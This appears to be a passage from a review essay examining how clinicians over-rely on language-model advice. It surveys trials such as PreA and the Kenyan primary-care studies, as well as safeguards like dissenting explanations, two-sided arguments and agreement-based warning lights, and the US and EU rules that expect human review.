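Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, studied advice closer to clinical prediction. They gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast-imaging reports, each with a stated risk of cancer and a short interpretation. Every report had two versions, one with a suitable risk and one with a wrong risk, and each resident saw only one of them. The two risks typically differed by about 41 percentage points.

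| Residents | Correct management with a suitable risk | Correct management with a wrong risk |
|---|---|---|
| First to third year | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Fourth and fifth year | 90.7% | 89.3% |

For cancers that the AI had labeled as lower risk, the junior residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The senior residents seem to have recognized the bad estimates, giving them a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 from the junior residents. However, each percentage in the table comes from only ten residents, and the reports may have been simpler than real ones because ChatGPT wrote them.

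Experience protected people less in the mammogram experiment described earlier, where wrong suggestions often misled even very experienced readers. The way the researchers introduced the system may be part of the reason. Sánchez explains that the first ten suggestions were always correct, to establish the system's credibility, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The residents had no such introduction, and about half of the estimates they saw were wrong, so an alert senior resident would soon have had reason to distrust them. Clinicians would come to trust a system that is usually right, much as the readers came to trust the mammogram system.

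In the skin-lesion study, people also deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgment. Columbia DBMI says this was true even of physicians, and that deference was particularly strong when a written explanation came first. So the physicians' resistance to bad explanations depended partly on having first judged the lesion themselves.

Showing advice first doesn't necessarily make clinicians worse on average. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. If the advice is usually right, deferring to it will usually help, but it will lead to errors when the advice is wrong.

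The physicians using CORA and the students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment all committed to an answer before seeing the advice. Their results may therefore underestimate how much people would defer to a prediction that reached them first. EHR-RAG predicts long stays at 11:59 pm on the day of admission, so the morning team would often see its answer before they had seen the patient.

### Trials in routine care

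Experiments in routine care are still rare. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 review that counted 4,609 peer-reviewed clinical studies of language models. Of these, 1,048 used real patient data, and only 19 of those 1,048 were prospective randomized trials.

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, ran a trial in 24 medical disciplines at two hospitals in western China. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients to see a specialist with or without first talking to PreA, a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. PreA asked about the patient's symptoms and history, then wrote a report for the specialist with possible diagnoses, tests and treatments. The 111 specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes for patients who hadn't used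 it.

Tao and colleagues checked whether the specialists were simply adopting PreA's conclusions. They trained a program to distinguish 576 clinical notes written after a PreA report from 300 written without one. Its F1 was 0.57, which is what coin tosses would score on average with this mix of notes. They also found no significant differences in the recorded histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatments. They call the result "compelling evidence" that doctors were not directly adopting what the model wrote.

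The evidence is much weaker than that. The researchers had specialists read the reports on the patients' phones to prevent copying, so it is hardly surprising that the notes lack PreA's wording. A specialist could still have accepted PreA's diagnosis and written it down in the usual style. If this led to a wrong diagnosis in 3% of cases, a program comparing whole notes across 24 disciplines would be very unlikely to detect it.

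Many notes were also incomplete. PreA's diagnoses agreed with the specialists' in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in at most 5.7%, so over a quarter of cases had no recorded diagnosis to compare. Among the rest, agreement was above 90%. That could mean that PreA was usually right, that specialists followed it, or both. Tao and colleagues had experts rate the quality of the reports and notes, but did not establish each patient's correct diagnosis or test how specialists responded to wrong advice.

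Of the 111 specialists in the trial, 72 said PreA was useful for their clinical decisions, and 63 of those valued its diagnostic suggestions. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that PreA left decisions unchanged. If the specialists were right, the notes were too crude a measure to detect its influence, including any harmful influence. If PreA didn't affect decisions, its benefits were in speed and communication.

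PreA was designed to give evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, partly to reduce anchoring on a first impression. But the trial compared PreA with no PreA, so it can't show whether the opposing evidence made any difference. With 15 seconds per report, the specialists can't have weighed much of it.

Two studies of a language model in Kenyan primary care assessed harm more directly. In the first, described by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, reviewers examined 1,469 visits at 16 clinics. They judged that the model had given actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final records. In 118 visits (8.0%), the model's advice fully removed an existing risk.

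Clinicians appeared to follow 58% of the harmful recommendations, but some may have already planned the same treatment, in which case the model reinforced a mistake without causing it. Subtracting the 67 visits with a harmful recommendation on record from the 118 with a benefit doesn't give a net benefit, because preventing one serious error may matter more than causing several small ones.

In the later study, a cluster-randomized trial with 9,691 patients, researchers randomly assigned groups of patients, rather than individuals, to care with or without the tool. They found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and judged that none of the serious adverse events was related to the tool. This is the best evidence here on patient outcomes, and it makes large short-term harm less likely.

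The overall rate of treatment failure within 14 days is much less informative about over-reliance. If the tool prevented treatment failure in 2 of every 100 patients and caused it in another 2, the rate would stay the same. A missed cancer or slowly worsening kidney disease might also cause no visible problem within 14 days. Many minor illnesses get better in that time whatever the treatment, which makes the effects of both good and bad advice harder to detect.

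### Do planted errors exaggerate the harm?

The Kenyan trial found no clear harm, while the trial in Pakistan found a 14-point loss. These results are compatible, because the effect of advice depends heavily on how often it is wrong. The CORA results show how. Let p be the physicians' accuracy without help, a the accuracy of the advice, r their relative AI reliance and s their relative self-reliance. If the advice is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the physician is right, then:

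change in accuracy = (1 − p) × a × r − p × (1 − a) × (1 − s)

The first product is the gain from correct advice and the second is the loss from wrong advice. At CORA's actual accuracy of 87.5%, the formula gives a net gain of about 13 points, close to the 11.8 that Chanda and colleagues observed. If half of the advice were wrong, as in the trial in Pakistan, and physicians responded to it in the same way, they would lose about 3 points. The gain and loss would cancel out at an accuracy of about 57%.

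Trials with planted errors can estimate how clinicians respond to a wrong answer, but not how a working system affects their overall accuracy. They may even exaggerate the response, because researchers can plant an error in any case, including an easy one, while a system's own mistakes tend to occur in difficult cases. CORA was wrong in 20% of the cases where the physician's first answer was wrong, but only 9% of the cases where that answer was right. Just over half of its errors were in cases the physician had first answered correctly, and only those errors could have led a physician to abandon a correct answer.

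Several features of clinical work also limit the harm from a bad answer. A nurse or pharmacist may question an order, a test may come back normal, or the patient may return. Clinicians also learn to ignore systems that bother them too often. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite research showing that clinicians accept fewer alerts as the same ones repeat.

Other differences suggest the opposite. The physicians in Pakistan had over 12 minutes per patient and knew that researchers were assessing them, while the Chinese specialists spent about three minutes on each consultation. Chanda and colleagues required physicians to judge every cited passage before giving a final answer, which few people would do on a busy ward. *Cognitive reshaping* also says people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify. Checking an exam answer takes some medical knowledge, but checking a prediction drawn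 from thousands of coded events could take hours.

A high error rate is also more realistic for clinical prediction than for diagnosis, because many of the predicted outcomes are uncommon. In the readmission test, 64 of EHR-RAG's 89 warnings were wrong if 35 patients were readmitted, as assumed earlier. An error rate of one in two, which looks extreme for a diagnostic assistant, would be an improvement on that. Clinicians may believe a well-argued false alarm, or they may have stopped reading the arguments by the time a warning is true.

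Field studies could settle some of this, but as reported, neither the PreA trial nor the Kenyan studies collected the data needed to measure over-reliance. Researchers have to know what the clinician thought before seeing the advice and whether the advice was right. From the final record alone, they can't tell a clinician who abandoned a correct plan from one who had the wrong plan all along. A few weeks of data also don't show whether clinicians gradually lose the skill to manage without the system, which Sebin and Karaman Sebin list among the effects that researchers have barely quantified.

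A better field study would ask clinicians to record their own judgment first in a random sample of visits, and have independent reviewers assess the advice later. If clinicians were right in 71% of visits, as in the CORA study, and 7.8% of visits involved harmful advice, as in Kenya, then a clinician would have a correct judgment to keep against bad advice in about 5.5% of visits. Estimating relative self-reliance to within about 10 points would take nearly 90 such visits, or around 1,600 in all, slightly more than the Kenyan reviewers examined. The estimate would probably still be somewhat too favorable, because recording their own judgment first would make clinicians less likely to defer to the advice.

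## Showing clinicians both sides, and other safeguards

Clinicians can weigh a counterargument only if they see it. EHR-RAG uses counterfactual evidence inside the system, where two advocates argue and a judge returns one label with its reasons. A hospital that displays only the judge's output gives its staff the kind of one-sided advice that misled many clinicians in the experiments above. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), another experiment with clinicians, also found severe over-reliance on written explanations.

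The alternative is to show clinicians the evidence for both outcomes, with or without a verdict. EHR-RAG already generates both arguments, so displaying them would need no extra calls to the model. If the arguments stay hidden, they can protect patients only by making wrong predictions rarer. Seeing them might also help clinicians catch the wrong predictions that remain, but it might lead them to doubt correct ones too.

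When a system is accurate, a little extra doubt about its right predictions can cancel out a large gain in catching wrong ones. In the CORA study, the physician was wrong and the advice right in 171 cases, and the reverse was true in only 48. A display that raised relative self-reliance from 65% to 80% would have saved about seven correct answers, but a fall in relative AI reliance from 64% to 60% would have lost about as many. So an experiment that reports only how often people followed wrong advice can't show whether a display helps overall.

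### A second model that disagrees

Reingold, Shen and Talati (2024), in *Dissenting Explanations*, compare a person who receives advice to a judge who has heard only one side. They had 178 people online decide whether each of 20 hotel reviews was real or fake. A simple statistical model gave a prediction for every review and was wrong about eight of them. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four displays:

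- the prediction alone
- the prediction, with the words that supported it highlighted
- the same, plus a second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported that
- one model's prediction, with the words for and against it highlighted

People who saw the second model's dissent followed significantly fewer wrong predictions than people who saw only supporting words, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Reingold and colleagues conclude that dissent reduces over-reliance without making people less accurate. But if accuracy stayed the same, people must also have followed fewer right predictions. For example, someone who rejects two more of the eight wrong predictions but gets the same score must also have rejected two more of the 12 right ones.

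The longer 2023 version of *Dissenting Explanations* supports this reading. It adds a group of 45 people who worked without help and got 61% of the reviews right, about the same as the other groups. People who saw the dissent agreed with the model about as often as people who had never seen its predictions. So the dissent seems to have canceled out the advice's influence without making people better at telling when the advice was wrong.

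This did no harm because the researchers had chosen reviews on which the model was only 60% accurate. On the whole collection it was about 87% accurate, while unaided people manage at most 62%, so ignoring it would usually be a mistake. The two models disagreed on only 10% of the reviews in the test set, so a system that showed an opposing view only when a second model disagreed would leave most of the good advice unchallenged. EHR-RAG, by contrast, writes an opposing argument for every patient, so the presence of one is not a sign that the prediction may be wrong.

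The source of the dissent may matter too. People who saw one model's words for and against a prediction followed more wrong predictions than people who saw a second model disagree. This is discouraging for EHR-RAG, because one model writes both of its arguments. But only the second group saw an opposite prediction, which may have mattered more than the source of the words.

### Leaving out the verdict

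Another option is for the system to explain each possible outcome, recommend none, and let the clinician decide. Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) call this "pro-hoc" support in *Never tell me the odds*.

Members of the same group in Milan later tested a version of this, which they call the Judicial protocol, on eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists (Fregosi, 2025, *How to Explain in XAI?*). The clinicians looked for fractures in 18 spine X-rays. They first diagnosed each image without help, then saw two heat maps of it, one supporting a fracture diagnosis and the other opposing it, and could change their answer. The designers wanted each map to be as persuasive as possible, so neither had to show faithfully how the system worked.

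The clinicians were no less accurate with the maps than without them, and the experienced ones improved. Less experienced clinicians became slightly more confident but not significantly more accurate, which is worrying. Fregosi suggests that interpreting two explanations may have been too demanding for them.

Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, say that the protocol may be an effective way to reduce automation bias. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the clinicians received no verdict and so had no wrong advice to follow, and no group received ordinary advice for comparison. Some of the improvement could also have come from looking at each X-ray twice. Leaving out the verdict also has a drawback, because a clinician who would have been wrong alone gets no right answer to adopt.

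The group has planned a larger comparison. *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, 2025) reports only the design, as data collection is still under way. Medical students and clinicians each diagnose ten written cases. For five, a simulated system recommends one diagnosis; for the other five, participants see two competing diagnoses, from either one system or two rival systems. The results could help settle whether dissent works better when it comes from a separate source.

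The study will provide little evidence about over-reliance, however. Each participant gets a single recommendation in five cases, and Fregosi plans for 80% of these recommendations to be right, so each participant would see only one wrong recommendation. Everyone also does these cases first, so practice could explain any later improvement, as the researchers acknowledge. Fregosi expects the single recommendation to give the higher accuracy. In the other cases, one of the two competing diagnoses is always correct. A real diagnostic system can't guarantee this, but when a prediction has only two possible outcomes, such as a long or short stay, one of them must be correct.

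### Lists and comparisons

Doctors often write a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. A language model can write one too, which might discourage doctors from settling on one answer too early. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a brief answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis.

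| Advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Followed when wrong | Followed when right | Gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 75% | 25–31% | 81–90% | 5.0 points |
| List of five | 65% | 63–80% | 75–88% | 2.5 points |
| Step by step | 80% | 30% | 91–94% | 12.2 points |

The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. For the list, accuracy and following refer to the top diagnosis. Only the gain from step-by-step explanations was statistically significant. The list did badly on every measure, and radiologists who saw it gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis at least twice as often as those who saw the other formats.

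But the list was wrong about seven cases, the brief answer about five and the step-by-step explanation about four. The list's errors may also have been harder to spot. The radiologists didn't record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so some may have reached GPT-4's wrong answer by themselves. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, radiologists got 95.8% right with the list and 94.0% with step-by-step explanations. Accuracy that high suggests the advice was right in nearly all of these cases, so this comparison can't show how the list affects responses to wrong advice.

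A ranked list also puts one diagnosis first and gives reasons why the others are less likely, rather than presenting two competing sides. It can leave out the right answer. In the paper's example of a woman whose cancer had started in her eye, the step-by-step explanation correctly identified melanoma, but the list of five diagnoses didn't include it. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of anything else. This problem should be much smaller for yes-or-no predictions, where the two answers cover every possibility.

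Explaining why one option is better than another doesn't necessarily help either. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) asked 628 members of the public to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. A simulated AI system was right 71.4% of the time. Some participants saw reasons for its choice, and others saw why that choice was better than the option most people would pick. GPT-4 wrote the explanations from a fixed outline.

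Participants followed 58% of the wrong suggestions with either kind of explanation. Overall accuracy was also about the same, at 58% with ordinary reasons and 56% with the comparison, so people probably followed right suggestions about as often with either. The comparison did help people learn. Those who had seen it got 47% of later questions right without the system, compared with 39% for those who had seen ordinary reasons. A clinician who learns more from the system might be better at catching its errors later, but the study tested only short-term learning.

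Buçinca and colleagues offer a good explanation for the lack of protection. When the system was wrong, the option it was compared with was even worse, so participants had to choose between two bad answers. That problem doesn't arise in a yes-or-no prediction, where the alternative to a wrong answer is always right. But the explanations shown to participants also always concluded that the system's choice was better. EHR-RAG's judge likewise describes the losing side and then explains why it lost, so its rationale may persuade clinicians in the same way even though it mentions counterfactual evidence.

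They also cite an experiment that is more like showing clinicians EHR-RAG's two arguments. People checking factual claims relied less on a language model's wrong verdicts when they saw its reasons why each claim might be true and why it might be false. This is encouraging, but people checking a general claim can often look for outside evidence, while nobody can look up whether a patient will still be in hospital next week.

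### "What if" explanations for therapists

Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, tested explanations based on altered cases. Seven therapists and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth, as if to drink. They scored each movement, then saw a neural network's score and could change their own. In one condition, a chart showed the three measurements that most influenced the network's score. In the other, the system also stated how those measurements would have to differ for its score to change, such as how much less the shoulder and elbow would have to move.

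With these "what if" statements, the therapists accepted 11 fewer of the network's 35 wrong scores and 6 fewer of its 21 right ones. Acceptance fell by 31 percentage points for wrong scores and 29 points for right ones, so the therapists became more skeptical in general. The laypeople did better, with falls of 56 points for wrong scores and 13 for right ones. Lee and Chew report the therapists' falls as 19% and 10% because they divide both numbers by all 56 decisions in each condition, which makes the therapists seem selective.

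More skepticism helped because the researchers had chosen cases in which five of every eight scores were wrong. If the therapists reacted the same way to a system that was right 80% of the time, they would avoid about 6 errors and make about 23 new ones in every 100 decisions. These estimates come from very few decisions by seven people, so they could easily be far off. But the example shows why researchers should test a safeguard at a realistic error rate, or at least report responses to right and wrong advice separately.

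The statements also took time to read. Therapists averaged 70 seconds per decision with the statements and 49 seconds without them. Across all participants, the average rose from 57 to 75 seconds.

| Study | Clinicians? | Language model? | Following wrong advice | Following right advice | Time or effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reingold and colleagues | No | No | Less with dissent | Probably less | No comparison given |
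| Judicial experiment | Yes, 16 | No | No advice given | No advice given | No figure given |
| Larger Judicial study | Yes, with students | No, simulated advice | Plans only | Plans only | Plans only |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Yes, 101 | Yes | More with a list | Slightly less than with other formats | List over three times as long as the brief answer |
| Buçinca and colleagues | No | Wording only | No change | Probably little change | No difference in reported mental effort |
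| Lee and Chew | Yes, 7 of 17 | No | Less | Less | 18 seconds more per decision |

None of these experiments gave clinicians a language model's arguments for and against a yes-or-no prediction. The obvious next step is an experiment in which all clinicians first record their own predictions. One group would then see EHR-RAG's verdict with the judge's reasons, and another would see the same verdict with both arguments. A third group could see both arguments without a verdict. If each group had 60 clinicians judging 20 past patients, and the system was wrong about five of them, each group would have about 210 chances to keep a correct judgment, assuming clinicians are right about 70% of the time unaided. That should be enough to detect an improvement of about 15 points in relative self-reliance between the two groups that see a verdict.

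### Ratings are a poor substitute

Asking clinicians whether a display helps is much easier than testing whether it does. In *CHORAL*, Koh, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses activity, sleep and phone data to forecast how psychiatric patients will be at their next visit. Separate language-model agents assess depression, anxiety, stress and sleep before seeing one another's conclusions. The system then combines their assessments and keeps any disagreements visible. Twenty-two psychiatry clinicians compared it with a single agent and rated it significantly higher for showing other interpretations, giving them grounds to challenge a forecast and helping them decide what to check.

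These ratings don't show that the clinicians rejected more wrong forecasts, since people can like a display because it makes them feel thorough. They can also dislike one because it makes them notice problems. In Lee and Chew's experiment, the display that led to fewer errors got worse ratings for usefulness, effort and trust. Average trust in the system fell from 74 to 45 out of 100, which was more appropriate because only 37.5% of its scores were right.

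CHORAL's forecasts also had a balanced accuracy of 67.3%, against 67.2% for assuming that each patient's condition would stay the same. CHORAL caught 40% of the deteriorations that this assumption always misses, which could be valuable. But since the balanced accuracies were almost the same, CHORAL must have made more mistakes about other patients. Four careful assessments could easily make such a forecast look more reliable than it is.

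### A warning light

A safeguard can also tell clinicians when to be suspicious without giving them an argument. In a 2026 trial with 72 physicians, cues about a language model's accuracy and a traffic-light signal from three other models together raised scores by 7.6 points. This gain is large enough to be useful, but the combined figure doesn't show how much each cue contributed. The average score also doesn't show whether physicians got better at catching wrong advice or at accepting right advice.

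An accuracy cue can correct a clinician's general level of trust, but it doesn't identify the wrong answers. A traffic light can. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and the light is green when the other models agree with it. If they agree with 85% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, the results are:

| Light | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
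| Green | 68 | 8 | 89% |
| Red | 12 | 12 | 50% |

A clinician who took extra care with the 24 red answers could catch up to 12 of the 20 errors. But the models may share many of their mistakes. If the other models agreed with 75% of the wrong answers, 71% of the red answers would be right, and 15 of the 20 errors would get a green light, which could make clinicians more confident in them.

A traffic light takes about a second to read, much less than two written arguments, but it gives no reasons, so a clinician who sees red knows only that something may be wrong. A combined design could show the opposing argument only when other models disagree. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) takes a related approach, in which people see reasons why a prediction might be wrong, but only when their trust in the system is high. Using high trust as the trigger would save reading time, but high trust is a problem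 only when the system doesn't deserve it. Disagreement between models seems a better trigger, as long as their errors are reasonably independent.

### What the rules expect of clinicians

Regulators in the United States and the European Union both rely on clinicians to catch errors. The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. In nonbinding guidance on this condition, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that developers describe the software's logic, data and testing in plain language, and point out missing information about the patient. It also warns that clinicians may not have time for an independent review when a decision is urgent.

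In January 2026, the FDA replaced the September 2022 version of this guidance. The earlier version treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device, partly because of automation bias. Under the new version, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. The clinician's review matters more in those cases because the software no longer has to offer alternatives. Showing both sides wouldn't be enough to qualify for the exemption, since the other conditions would still apply.

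Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, which includes understanding a system's limits and being able to override it. It also specifically requires that the people responsible for oversight be able to remain aware of automation bias. Organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties cover AI in medical devices that need outside certification. They were originally due to apply to those devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until as late as August 2028.

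Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since planted errors misled even the specially trained physicians in Pakistan. Explanations don't reliably make up for this. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that in the 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues, biased predictions lowered accuracy by 9.1 points when shown with explanations, only slightly less than without them.

### Real review and apparent review

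A two-sided display can make review more meaningful by giving the clinician specific facts to check. Suppose EHR-RAG had wrongly predicted a long stay for the aneurysm patient. The argument for a short stay would have included her quick return to consciousness and her improving blood gases. The doctor could have confirmed both in her record within a minute or two, and might then have rejected the prediction. A doctor shown only the judge's reasons for a long stay might never have looked for these signs.

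But checking both arguments may not reveal the basis of the prediction, because they can be accurate and still leave out a shortcut or the judge's default rule. Developers could easily display the rule whenever it decides a case, but they can't display a shortcut they don't know about.

A clinician who reads two opposing arguments may also reasonably assume that the system has covered the whole record, when its searches may have returned only a small part of it. If both searches missed an important diagnosis, nothing on the screen would show that. Links from each claim to the original entry would make it easier to check what the system found, but the clinician would still have to open the record to find what it missed.

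Clinicians also need enough time. One of the 12 psychiatrists whom Koh and colleagues interviewed before designing CHORAL said, "There simply is not time to read through lengthy text." Others wanted a summary first, with details available if needed. This is sensible, but a summary with a verdict at the top brings back the problem of one-sided advice, because busy clinicians may stop there. A better compromise would be a short summary of the strongest fact on each side, with the verdict hidden until the clinician has recorded a judgment.

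Even this would slow clinicians down, and some would click through it without thinking. A hospital could test whether the second argument helps by recording how often clinicians accept wrong predictions and reject right ones, with and without it. If neither rate changed, the hospital would have a record that clinicians had reviewed both sides, but its patients would be no safer.
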